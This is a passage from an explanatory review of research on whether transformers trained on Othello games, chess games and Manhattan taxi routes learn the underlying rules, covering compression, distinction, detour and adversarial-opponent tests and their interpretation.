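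*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the idea to a network's internal activity by comparing the sets of neurons that become active after two inputs. For inputs that lead to the same state, its compression score is the number of neurons active in both cases divided by the number active in either. For inputs that lead to different states, its distinction score is one minus that ratio. These scores need no sampled continuations, but they don't measure which moves the network allows. A network could use different neurons after two sequences and still allow exactly the same moves.

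A tester can also ask a model for the position directly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark based on ten million games, tests whether a model can produce the exact board from a list of legal moves. It includes games of random legal moves to check whether the model can track the position in games unlike those it was trained on.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, also ask the model for the board, but they score it by the moves it permits. They argue that counting correct squares can be misleading, because a board missing only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but makes no sense as a chess position. They play series of m random legal moves from the model's board and check whether each whole series is legal on the true board. Precision is the share of these series that pass. Recall is the share of series played from the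 true board that are legal on the model's board.

Testing long series takes many samples. If each move has a 50% chance of remaining legal, a series of ten stays legal about once in 1,000 attempts. Harang and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of staying legal at each step and multiply the results. By their analysis, the number of samples needed then grows with the square of the series length instead of exponentially. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 online chess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. Its average precision for four-move series fell from about 0.6 on the shortest games to about 0.015 on the longest.

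This method needs no cutoff or access to the model's probabilities, but its results depend on the wording of the request. It also averages over all continuations, so a large interior can hide an error. For example, if the true board in six-row cumulative Connect-4 is empty and the model reports one disc in column 1, precision is perfect for move series of any length that fit on the reported board. Recall is perfect for series of up to five moves and falls by only one part in 117,649 at six. The measure is better suited to chess, where a misplaced piece usually changes the legal moves immediately.

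## What did these tests find in models of taxi routes and Othello?

Vafa and colleagues tested five networks, three trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and two on Othello games. Three did badly, even though about 95% or more of their predicted moves were legal. A fourth had mixed results, and the fifth scored almost perfectly. The two that did best were trained on random routes or random games.

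### The Manhattan routes

The taxi study started from records of real rides in early 2014, which include the pickup and drop-off points but not the turns in between. The researchers matched these points to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each two-way street as two. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. A direction is legal if a street leaves the current intersection that way, and the end marker is legal only at the destination.

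Since the records didn't include the turns, the researchers generated them in three ways:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route between the two ends of each ride, which gave 2.9 million training routes.
- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest routes on 50 copies of the map, in which random changes to the length of each street stood in for traffic. This gave 31 million routes.
- Random walks: routes that start at a random intersection and take random streets, with the last intersection named as the destination. This gave 91 million routes.

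They trained networks with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each kind of route, they kept the network that better predicted routes held back from training, which was the smaller one for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two kinds. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and the test routes.

The networks were good at planning routes. When the researchers gave them new pairs of start and end points and always took the direction rated most probable by the network, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were also the shortest possible.

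| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

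Random guessing can't explain the legal-move scores. An average intersection has just over two outgoing streets, so a random choice among the eight compass directions would be legal only about 27% of the time. But the legal-move scores are almost identical for three networks whose results on the other tests clearly differ.

The random-walk network distinguished different positions almost perfectly. But for half of the pairs of routes that led to the same position, it generated a continuation after one route and rejected the same continuation after the other.

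That 0.50 can come from a very low error rate. If the 30 continuations average 40 directions each, a pair of routes has to pass 1,200 checks against the 1% cutoff. If failures are independent, a failure rate of about one in 1,700 checks would fail half the pairs. With continuations of a single direction, about 98% of pairs would pass at the same error rate, which is close to the network's perfect score when the researchers compared only the next direction.

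The shortest-paths network also did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets. The researchers report this pattern without explaining it.

### Drawing the map that the routes imply

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map that each network's routes implied. They had the network generate a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. An algorithm then built a map from these routes.

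1. It started with the real intersections in their real places and no streets.
2. When a direction matched a real street, it added that street.
3. When a direction didn't match any street, it added a false one. It chose the end point that let the route continue for as long as possible.
4. It allowed at most one street in each direction from an intersection, at most four streets in all, and no street longer than half a mile. It gave up on routes that it couldn't fit within these limits.

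The algorithm therefore used real streets whenever it could. Even so, the map for the random-walk network did not look much like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers above neighbouring streets.

A network with the right map might still make occasional mistakes, so the researchers added a control. About 20% of the random-walk network's routes in this exercise were invalid. To match that rate, the researchers took correct routes and changed a direction at random in 20% of them. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes.

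The control makes it unlikely that isolated errors produced the strange map. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the network represents the streets correctly but sometimes loses track of its location. If a single direction in a correct route is wrong, the rest still fits the real streets from the next intersection, so the algorithm will usually draw a short false street to that intersection. But if the network loses track of its location, its later directions may fit some other part of the city. The algorithm then draws a false street to that part, so the same number of bad routes produces a stranger map.

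The random pairs were also harder to route between than the training pairs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found that the random pairs were a median of 32 moves apart, while training routes started 9 moves from their destination. But distance can't be the whole explanation. In another version, Vafa and colleagues drew the pairs as they had for training, and although more than 95% of the 50,000 routes were valid, the errors still produced an incoherent map.

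An invalid route doesn't always contain an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues reran the exercise, 19% of rides failed to reach the destination, but only 8.5% took a street that doesn't exist. Many of the others probably used up the limit of 99 moves, since a network trained on random walks tends to wander. If the original routes failed in the same way, the control had more routes with an illegal turn than the network's output, and still gave the better map.

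### What happens after a wrong turn

The researchers used the detour test to check whether these faults matter in use. As a network generated a route, they replaced some of its directions with other legal ones. For random detours they picked the replacement at random, and for adversarial detours they used the legal direction the network rated lowest. They always left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table shows the share of routes that were valid from start to finish.

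| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% of turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
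| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The 1% column is the most informative for the shortest-paths network, whose training routes average about 38 turns. Replacing 1% of turns leaves about 68% of routes of that length without a detour. The network completed 69% of its routes with random detours and 66% with adversarial ones, with a standard error of about five points. So a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin nearly every route that had one.

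The random-walk network handled detours far better. It still completed 97% of its routes when the researchers replaced half of its directions with random ones, and its performance dropped sharply only when they replaced three-quarters. MIT's article, however, says that the detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

### Wrong map or lost position?

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues dispute this for the random-walk network, arguing that it has learned an accurate map and fails because it sometimes fails to track its location.

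They first examined the compression test by reading the current intersection from the network's internal activations at the point where the two routes meet. The reading was correct for both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including 94 that failed the test. The network therefore represented both routes as leading to the same place, and the failures arose later, during the continuations.

A further experiment kept the two routes the same but moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, and illegal moves became more common. Part of this fall comes from the test itself, because a longer continuation has more directions that can drop below the cutoff. But the result shows that the score depends heavily on how hard the rest of the ride is, not only on whether the network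 treats the two routes as equivalent.

The network did worst when it had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the map-drawing exercise. Adversarial detours also lead to these positions, because they force the network to take the direction it rates lowest, which nearly always points away from the destination. Individual forced moves did not disrupt the network's internal record of where it was more than other moves did.

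The researchers then strengthened the internal signal for the correct intersection after every move. With adversarial detours in three turns out of four, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Errors in tracking the current intersection therefore explain some of the network's failures. Most of the failures remained, so this experiment alone doesn't show that these errors explain them all.

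The two groups are partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by a network's outputs, and the random-walk network still fails by that definition, because it made an illegal move on 25.6% of the rides with adversarial detours in the reanalysis. But outputs alone can't show whether the network has the wrong streets or applies the right ones at the wrong intersection. The reanalysis makes the second explanation more likely for this network.

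Beckmann and colleagues could read 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the random-walk network, but only 12.7% in the shortest-paths network and 17.1% in the noisy one. The original probe scores for those two networks, 91% and 92%, are much higher because they measure accuracy across all test examples, so they can be high even if the probe is unreliable at many rarely visited intersections.

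### The two Othello networks

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested the networks that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games and on random games. The detour rows give the share of games in which every move was legal.

| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
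| No detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random detours, 1% of moves | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random detours, 10% of moves | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Random detours, 50% of moves | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial detours, 1% of moves | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial detours, 10% of moves | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial detours, 50% of moves | 0.00 | 0.97 |

An untrained network scored 0.00 on compression, 0.02 on distinction precision and 0.14 on recall. The championship network also scored 0.00 on compression. The random-game network's lowest detour score was 0.96, when adversarial moves replaced a quarter of its own.

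The legal-move test had already ranked the two Othello networks correctly when Li and colleagues measured error rates of about 5% for the championship network and 0.01% for the other. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless write that the usual tests show the two performing similarly. The taxi networks better demonstrate what the newer tests add, because their legal-move scores were nearly the same.

A network with a 5% error rate played only legal games when there were no detours, although that rate implies around three errors in a game of about 60 moves. The 5% rate comes from games between human players, while in the detour test the network mostly follows its own choices. The perfect score may also rest on very few different games. Othello has no origin and destination to vary, so every game starts from the same board, and a network that always plays its most probable move will repeat the same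 game.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, tested the championship network on positions from 1,000 games of random legal moves. Its top choice was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time for the sixteenth move, after 15 random ones. Accuracy was lowest after sequences of roughly 10 to 30 moves. They suggest that the network may get through the opening by memorising surface patterns, since there are few legal moves at that stage. (They put the training set at about 132,000 games, but that is the size of the larger of the two collections that Li and colleagues combined and then split into training and validation games.)

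The 95% average is about the same as the network's score on championship games, and it helps to explain the detour results. If a network has a 5% chance of an illegal move at every turn, independently of the others, only about 5% of its 60-move games will be fully legal. The championship network had the same share of fully legal games with 10% random detours. So the network probably keeps most of its ability to find legal moves after a detour. The score probably falls from 1.00 to 0.05 because the network leaves a line of play that it handles perfectly and then makes errors at about its normal rate, and a single error is enough to fail the game.

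### Could the low scores reflect strategy?

The networks with the worst scores had all learned from efficient routes or from games that people were trying to win. The main objection to the results is that such networks give low probabilities to moves that are legal but bad. A network that had learned the rules would then score badly for avoiding bad moves if the test treated any move below 1% as forbidden.

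The objection is strong against the distinction scores. A driver with a perfect map who always takes the shortest route would accept only one direction at almost every intersection. Most of the continuations that separate two positions are not on the driver's route, so recall would be low. The driver would also reject many turns that are legal but lead the wrong way, so precision would be low too. The shortest-paths network's scores of 0.35 and 0.20 are therefore weak evidence of whether it has learned the streets.

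The compression scores are harder to explain this way. The perfect driver takes the same route from a given intersection to a given destination, however they reached the intersection, and so scores 1. The shortest-paths network scored 0.10. In Othello, too, a preference for good moves should favor much the same moves after two sequences that lead to the same board.

The cutoff doesn't fully answer the objection, because a tiny difference in a mediocre move's probability can put the move above or below 1%. With 30 continuations that run to the end of the game, a pair of Othello openings usually involves more than 1,000 moves where this could happen. The championship network's 0.00 could come from many such small differences, so it doesn't show that the network treats the two openings as unrelated.

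The detour test answers the objection better because it has no cutoff and doesn't penalize a network for avoiding legal moves. The network only has to find one legal move at a time. After a wrong turn, the perfect driver would find a new shortest route and score 1.00 at every detour rate. A strong Othello player would still make a legal move after a blunder. Strategy can't explain why a network's top choice is illegal, either in this test or in the 12% of cases that Rohekar and colleagues found after 15 random moves.

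The detour results don't rule out a weaker form of the objection. In the shortest-paths data, each pair of origin and destination has exactly one route, so after a detour the network has to continue a sequence that could never have appeared in its training data. Its illegal turns may show that what it learned doesn't extend to such sequences, not that it learned false streets. This is still a failure to have the rules, because the streets are the same whether or not the driver is on the shortest route, but it is a less dramatic failure than the reconstructed maps suggest.

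Models trained on purposeful play don't always fail this way. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that the top move of Allie, a network trained on human chess games, was legal 99.9% of the time in randomly generated games, where many positions are unlike those in human play.

### Why random records reveal more of the rules

If a position has ten legal moves, each has a 10% chance of coming next in a random game, and illegal moves have no chance. The best possible prediction matches these probabilities, so a network can make it only by learning exactly which moves are legal.

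A network trained on expert games should give a probability of 0.1% to a legal move that experts play once in a thousand times, and zero to an illegal move. That difference has very little effect on how well the network predicts. Random play, as Keyon Vafa explained in MIT's article, shows "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make".

Random records also contain more unusual positions and more ways of reaching each one. This variety matters because next-token training doesn't require a network to form a single summary of its position. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look back at every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction. It can therefore predict well from patterns in past moves without compressing them into a position that it updates after each move. If the training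 records never continue from the same position after very different histories, training doesn't penalize a network for treating those histories differently.

Teoh and colleagues propose changing the training so that the network also learns to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues tested this addition by comparing two networks of the same size trained on random walks. The network with the addition scored 0.556 on compression and 78.5% on the detour test, compared with 0.523 and 77.5% for the network without it. These gains are much smaller than the gap between the shortest-paths and random-walk networks. Changes to training may help more when the data are poor. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better robustness to 1% detours on shortest-path routes after training networks to predict several tokens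 at once.

The random records were also larger, which could account for some of their advantage. For the taxi networks, the amount of training is an unlikely explanation. The noisy-shortest-paths network had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in total, going through its 1.7 billion tokens five times while the random-walk network went through 4.7 billion once. It still scored about as badly as the much smaller shortest-paths network. However, the random-walk set contained three times as many different routes. In Othello, the random set was well over a hundred times larger than the championship set, so these experiments can't separate the effect of random play from that of having more games.

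The Othello network trained on random games passed the compression, distinction and detour tests almost perfectly, and Vafa and colleagues say it recovers the true world model. Networks trained on game records can therefore learn the rules.

That conclusion is slightly too strong if recovery means exact prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the random-game network gives to all illegal moves at each move of a game. The total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. The network's top choice is almost always legal, but if it picked moves at random according to its probabilities, about one in 14 would be illegal at that point. The compression test can miss these errors, because a network that allows the same illegal move after both sequences still passes.

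## Can a chess model with 99.9% legal moves be led into an illegal one?

Yes, an opponent that looks one move ahead could provoke an illegal move in nearly every game from most of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested. The opponent makes only legal moves, chosen to draw an illegal reply. If it succeeds, the game so far is called an adversarial sequence, a series of legal moves after which the model's most probable next move is illegal.

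### The networks and their opponent

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, all using the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Three of their six datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three are curated: 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games that the chess engine Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

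They trained networks on each dataset with four objectives. The first was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second was to spread probability evenly over the legal moves. The other two combined each of these with the task of reporting the board. The networks trained on the three largest datasets had legal-move scores between 99.75% and 99.98% on games they had not seen, while those trained on 500,000 games scored between 94.65% and 96.71%.

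The opponent plays White. Write s for the moves so far and M(b | s, a) for the probability that the model gives to reply b after White plays a. For each legal move a, the opponent computes

f(a) = the largest value of M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b,

and it plays the move with the highest f(a). Suppose the model's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 5% after one White move and 30% after another. The opponent then plays the second move. If the model still gives some legal reply 50%, it makes that reply and the opponent tries again on its next turn.

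The model always picks its most probable continuation, so this opponent would play the same game every time from the same start. To get varied games, the researchers began from 1,000 different ten-move sequences from the model's training data, counting each player's turn as one move. They also tried simpler opponents that played random legal moves, the legal moves the model rated highest, or those it rated lowest. The last opponent follows the adversarial version of the detour test.

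A model is sound if the move it picks is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A single sequence that leads it to pick an illegal move disproves soundness, and no probability cutoff is needed because only the picked move counts. A failed search for such a sequence doesn't prove soundness, because the opponent may have missed one.

The ordinary legal-move test had already shown that none of the 24 networks was sound, since even a score of 99.98% means two illegal moves in 10,000 positions. Playing them against the opponent also measures how easily legal play can reach such failures.

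### How often the opponent succeeded

The network trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction had a legal-move score of 99.86%. The one-move-ahead opponent, which aims directly at illegal replies, provoked an illegal move in 97% of games. Random moves did so in 67%, the moves the model ranked lowest in 52%, and those it ranked highest in 17%. Playing the lowest-ranked moves was therefore no more effective than playing at random.

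These percentages overstate how often the model made illegal moves, because a wrong prediction that the game has ended also counts as a success. Against the strongest opponent, the model made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted the end of the game in 50.2%. Against random moves, the figures were 9.3% and 16.4%, which leaves about 42 points of the 67% unexplained. Most of the rest probably comes from games that ran longer than any in the training data.

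None of this network's training games ended by resignation or an agreed draw, so predicting the end of a game at the wrong point is a mistake about the rules. The researchers also gave the network complete games that ended in checkmate or stalemate. It predicted the end after the last move and nowhere earlier in only 68% of them.

Average game lengths help explain how a network with a 99.86% score could make an illegal move in 44.5% of games against the strongest opponent. The score amounts to about 1.4 illegal moves per 1,000. Against random moves, the network made about 53 replies per game and an illegal move in 9.3% of games, which is close to its usual rate at roughly 1.7 per 1,000 replies. Against the strongest opponent, it made only about 26 replies per game, and the rate rose to about 17 per 1,000.

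The search alone could produce much of the tenfold increase, even without large gaps in the model's knowledge of the rules. A chess position has around 30 legal moves, so over 26 turns the opponent examines nearly 800 positions. If the model's illegal moves were scattered among these at the usual rate, the opponent could reach at least one in about two-thirds of games. The success rate is therefore compatible with rare, isolated errors.

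Balogh and Jelasity argue that the errors are not isolated. When they repeated the test with the model drawing each token at random from its four most probable ones, the strongest opponent still succeeded in 96% of games. They infer that this opponent must be leading the model into positions where many of its options are illegal. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because random draws make errors more likely against any opponent. For an opponent that played the model's own preferred moves, the success rate rose from 17% to 32%.

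### Why the Lichess model looked robust

The network trained on Lichess games with next-token prediction had almost the same legal-move score, 99.85%, but the strongest opponent led it into an illegal move in only about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network was keeping games close to positions like those in its training data. A network trained on skilled play concentrates its probability on a few good moves, so its replies tend to bring the game back towards such positions. The opponent controls only half of the moves and may never get the game far enough from them to cause an illegal move.

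To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones. The table shows how often each opponent then succeeded.

| Opponent's moves | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at an illegal reply | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| Random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| Model's least preferred | 7% | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Model's most preferred | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |

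The rise fits their explanation, but the new openings are longer as well as stranger. A position 60 moves into a game may be harder for the model than one 10 moves in, however the players reached it. Testing the model from positions 60 moves into ordinary human games would separate the two effects.

Random moves also have a low success rate against the Lichess network because it plays well and soon checkmates an opponent that moves at random. These games lasted about 50 moves on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the random-game network. The Lichess network made an illegal move in 4.9% of them, or roughly 1.9 per 1,000 replies, which is no better than the random-game network's 1.7. It made fewer illegal moves per game because its games were about half as long.

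Resignations further complicate the Lichess results. About 70% of the games in that dataset stop before the rules would end them, usually just after a blunder. A network that predicts an ending there may be imitating people accurately, and chess players may resign at any time. When the opponent played the model's own preferred moves, wrong endings accounted for 21 of the 29 percentage points and illegal moves for only three. When the network played both sides, it failed in 43% of games, slightly more often than against the strongest opponent.

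Balogh and Jelasity accept that the Lichess network may have overfitted to early endings, but they don't think this explains their results in general. Networks trained on random games or Stockfish games also predict endings wrongly, and those datasets contain no resignations. For the Lichess network, separate rates for illegal moves and wrong endings are more informative than the combined success rate.

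### Beyond the longest training game

Many of the networks fail abruptly once a game passes 150 moves. The researchers had removed all longer games from the training data. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the networks don't rely on an internal representation of the board that is independent of game length.

The failure shows that the networks can't apply the rules to arbitrarily long games, but it is weaker evidence about what they do in the first 150 moves. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in a sequence and combines it with the token at that place. Training never adjusted the vectors for places past the end of the longest training game, so they could disrupt a network that had followed the board perfectly up to that point.

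The limit also distorts the comparison between training objectives. Against random moves, the Lichess network trained to spread its probability evenly over legal moves failed in 91% of games, compared with 11% for the one trained on next-token prediction. But illegal moves and wrong endings account for only 17 of the 91 points. The games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, so most came close to the limit or passed it. A network trained this way doesn't favor winning moves, so its games continue until it fails because of their length.

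The same objective seems to help by a fairer measure, average game length. For networks trained on 10 million random games, it lengthened the average game against the strongest opponent from 52 moves to 81. Balogh and Jelasity see the objective as a more explicit way of teaching the rules. Adding the task of reporting the board made little difference.

More data also helped. With 10 million random games instead of 500,000, the strongest opponent's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%, but the average game lasted 52 moves instead of 21. The share of games with an illegal move fell from 84% to 45%. Part of that drop is misleading, because wrong endings rose from 15% to 50%, and a game that ends this way can't contain a later illegal move.

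Balogh and Jelasity list the use of a single architecture as their main limitation, but they also repeated the experiment on 24 networks of the same size built on the design of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. These did slightly worse. From familiar openings, the strongest opponent led the Lichess version into an illegal move in 66% of games. Most failures came before move 150, and some of the networks could still make legal moves after it. Balogh and Jelasity suspect they could do so because LLaMA uses an encoding based on rotations instead of a separate vector for each place.

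So the failures are not limited to GPT-2. But both designs are transformers, and all 48 networks are tiny compared with current language models. The experiments can't show how a much larger network would do.

The strongest opponent can also be improved. A variant that summed the probabilities of all the illegal replies, instead of using only the largest, raised the success rate against the original Lichess network from 39% to 48%. A program that looked several moves ahead might do better still, so the success rates are best read as a lower bound on what a determined adversary could achieve. They don't estimate how often the model errs in normal play, because these programs need access to the model's probabilities and ordinary players don't try to provoke illegal replies.

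### A network that is given the board

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different design. Its 270-million-parameter network takes a text description of the current board as input, so it doesn't need to infer the position from a list of moves. The researchers trained it on about 525 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's choice of move.

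They first removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Then they tested the network on such positions and on others unlike those it had trained on.

| Test | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles and familiar positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% |
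| Other positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Other positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions allowed in Chess960 | 96.5% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% |
| Full games of standard chess | 99.92% |
| Full games of Chess960 | 99.36% |
| Full games of Horde | 95.96% |

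The network had never trained on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, or on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no other pieces.

The scores on shuffled starting positions are less impressive than they look. The pawns stand on their usual squares, so moving the d-pawn two squares forward is legal in all of these positions. A predictor that ignored the board and always played this move would score 100%, better than the network. The network moved the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions. Its 99.36% score over full Chess960 games is much better evidence that it can apply the rules to unfamiliar arrangements.

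All four of the model's illegal moves in 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, which can't legally move because that would expose its own king to capture. But 342 of the puzzles had a pinned piece on the board, so the model usually handled pins correctly. It never moved a piece in a way that type of piece can't move.

On ordinary positions, the two designs are harder to tell apart than their conclusions suggest. The board-reading network made no illegal moves in 2,000 familiar positions, while the Lichess network made 15 per 10,000. At the Lichess network's error rate, a network would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 2,000 positions. In full games of standard chess, the board-reading network made eight illegal moves per 10,000.

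Nobody played the one-move-ahead opponent against the board-reading network. Such an opponent examines about 800 positions in a game of 26 turns. If the network's eight errors per 10,000 were scattered at random over those positions, the opponent could reach at least one error in nearly half of games. The network's high scores on unfamiliar positions therefore don't contradict the results of Balogh and Jelasity, who searched for failures rather than measuring average legality on positions chosen in advance.

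The board-reading network had three times as many parameters, which may have helped it, but its training data wasn't more varied. The Lichess dataset contains over 1.1 billion moves, about twice as many as the 525 million positions.

### Missing rules or a lost position?

The success of the board-reading network suggests that a transformer can learn most of the rules of chess from examples of play. This makes it more plausible that networks trained on move lists often fail because they lose track of the position, but doesn't prove it, since a different network with different training may have learned different rules.

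Balogh and Jelasity tried to answer the question by sorting the errors. If a model moves a piece from an empty square, or moves one of its opponent's pieces, it clearly has the wrong position. But the two most common kinds of error, like the blocked moves that Toshniwal and colleagues found, could have either cause. One was choosing a piece that had no legal move, for example because it couldn't block a check. The other was a mixed group that included jumping over pieces, invalid castling and moving the king next to the opposing king.

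The strongest opponent caused more of these ambiguous errors than the others did. Networks trained on random games or on the even-spread objective had the most trouble with king moves, while those trained on large curated datasets with next-token prediction had the most trouble with pawn moves. The researchers describe the ambiguous errors as related to knowledge of the rules, but their classification can't rule out that the network had lost track of the position.

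The benchmark *Chess-World-Model* provides more direct evidence that networks lose track of the position, because it scores the board a network reports rather than the legality of its moves. The largest transformer reported the board correctly after 99.96% of moves in human games but only 72.93% in random games. The random games averaged 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games. When the researchers cut the random games to the lengths of the human games, the largest network of each of four designs, including the transformer, scored between 96.6% and 99.0%.

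Length therefore explains most of the drop, but unfamiliar play also raises the error rate. At equal lengths, the rate rose from at most 0.05% in human games to between 1% and 3.4% in random ones. Some of these errors may not affect how the pieces can move, because the score also requires the right move counters. Still, the networks received the correct board at every step of training and tracked it less accurately when play became random. The Lichess network of Balogh and Jelasity, trained only to predict moves, faced the same kind of change after a random opening.

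Models also break the rules that protect the king when they are given the board, so losing track of the position probably isn't the whole explanation. All four of the board-reading network's illegal puzzle moves broke such a rule. Large language models show a similar weakness on boards with randomly placed pieces. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that when the player was in check, the share of illegal moves ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 to 99.3% for the much older GPT-3.5. Allie did very well in random games overall, but it shares this weakness. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that its top move was legal in only 96.6% of the random-game positions where it was in check.

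Check severely tests both abilities. The player must find one of the few moves that end the threat, which requires knowing the exact positions of the king, the attacker and every piece that could block or capture. A small error about the board that would be harmless in other positions can make the chosen move illegal.

To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could take a position where a network chose an illegal move and reach it again through a different order of legal moves. If the network no longer chose the illegal move, it had probably tracked the position incorrectly the first time. If it chose the same illegal move after many different orders, a missing or incomplete rule would be more likely.

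## What do networks learn in place of the rules?

Researchers have also looked inside the networks to tell whether a network lacks a rule or has lost track of the position. The most studied is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network that Li and colleagues trained on random Othello games. Much of its behaviour seems to come from many local checks, each specific to a few squares. Researchers disagree about whether these checks replace the rules or are how the network represents them.

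### Valid moves without the rule

A learner can produce valid sequences without working out which rules make them valid. The distinction between these two abilities goes back to Gold's 1967 theorem. In Gold's setting, the learner has a list of candidate languages, sees valid strings from one of them, and guesses which language they came from after each string. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again.

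In Cumulative Connect-4, no learner can always identify the number of rows if the board may have any number, including infinitely many, and the learner sees only legal sequences of moves. An adversary can show it sequences that fit on one row until it guesses one row, then sequences that fit on two rows until it guesses two, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, it fails to identify a board of that height. Otherwise, it changes its guess forever and never identifies the infinite board, on which all these sequences are legal.

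Yet a learner in this position can easily produce legal moves without using the number of rows, because the least-used-column predictor gives legal moves at every board height.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that this gap is general. For any countable list of candidate languages that each contain infinitely many strings, there is a method that eventually produces only valid strings it hasn't seen before, whichever language is the true one. The method doesn't have to identify the language, and it may never produce large parts of it.

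The theorem establishes what is possible for some learner, but not what training does to a network. Next-token prediction on random games also requires more than producing one valid move at a time. The theorem therefore weakens the inference that a network knows the rules because it makes valid moves, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack the rules.

### Eight layers for 60 moves

Othello-GPT can't follow a game in the obvious way, by updating the board after every move, because a full game would take 60 successive updates. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed at earlier moves, but not what the same layer or a higher one computed at those moves. The longest chain of calculations is therefore eight layers long, however many moves the game has.

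*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a shallow network can still reproduce an automaton exactly. One way is to treat each move as a table that gives the next position for every current position. Combining the tables of two neighbouring moves gives one table for the pair, and combining two pairs gives a table for four moves. Sixty moves then take six rounds of combining. The number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, but for many automata a fixed number is enough. In cumulative Connect-4, for example, the height of a column is the number of times the column appears in the record, so a network can find the height by counting all the moves at once.

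Liu and colleagues call such a solution a shortcut because it needs fewer layers than the game has moves. It is exact for sequences up to the length the network has room for. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a pattern that works on the usual test data and fails elsewhere. A trained network's solution can be a shortcut in both senses. Liu and colleagues found that the shallow solutions their networks learned could be brittle on unfamiliar sequences.

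Their general construction doesn't work for Othello because it needs a network whose width grows with the number of positions, and Othello has far too many. Othello-GPT must therefore use either a method more specific to the game or an approximation.

### One position, step by step

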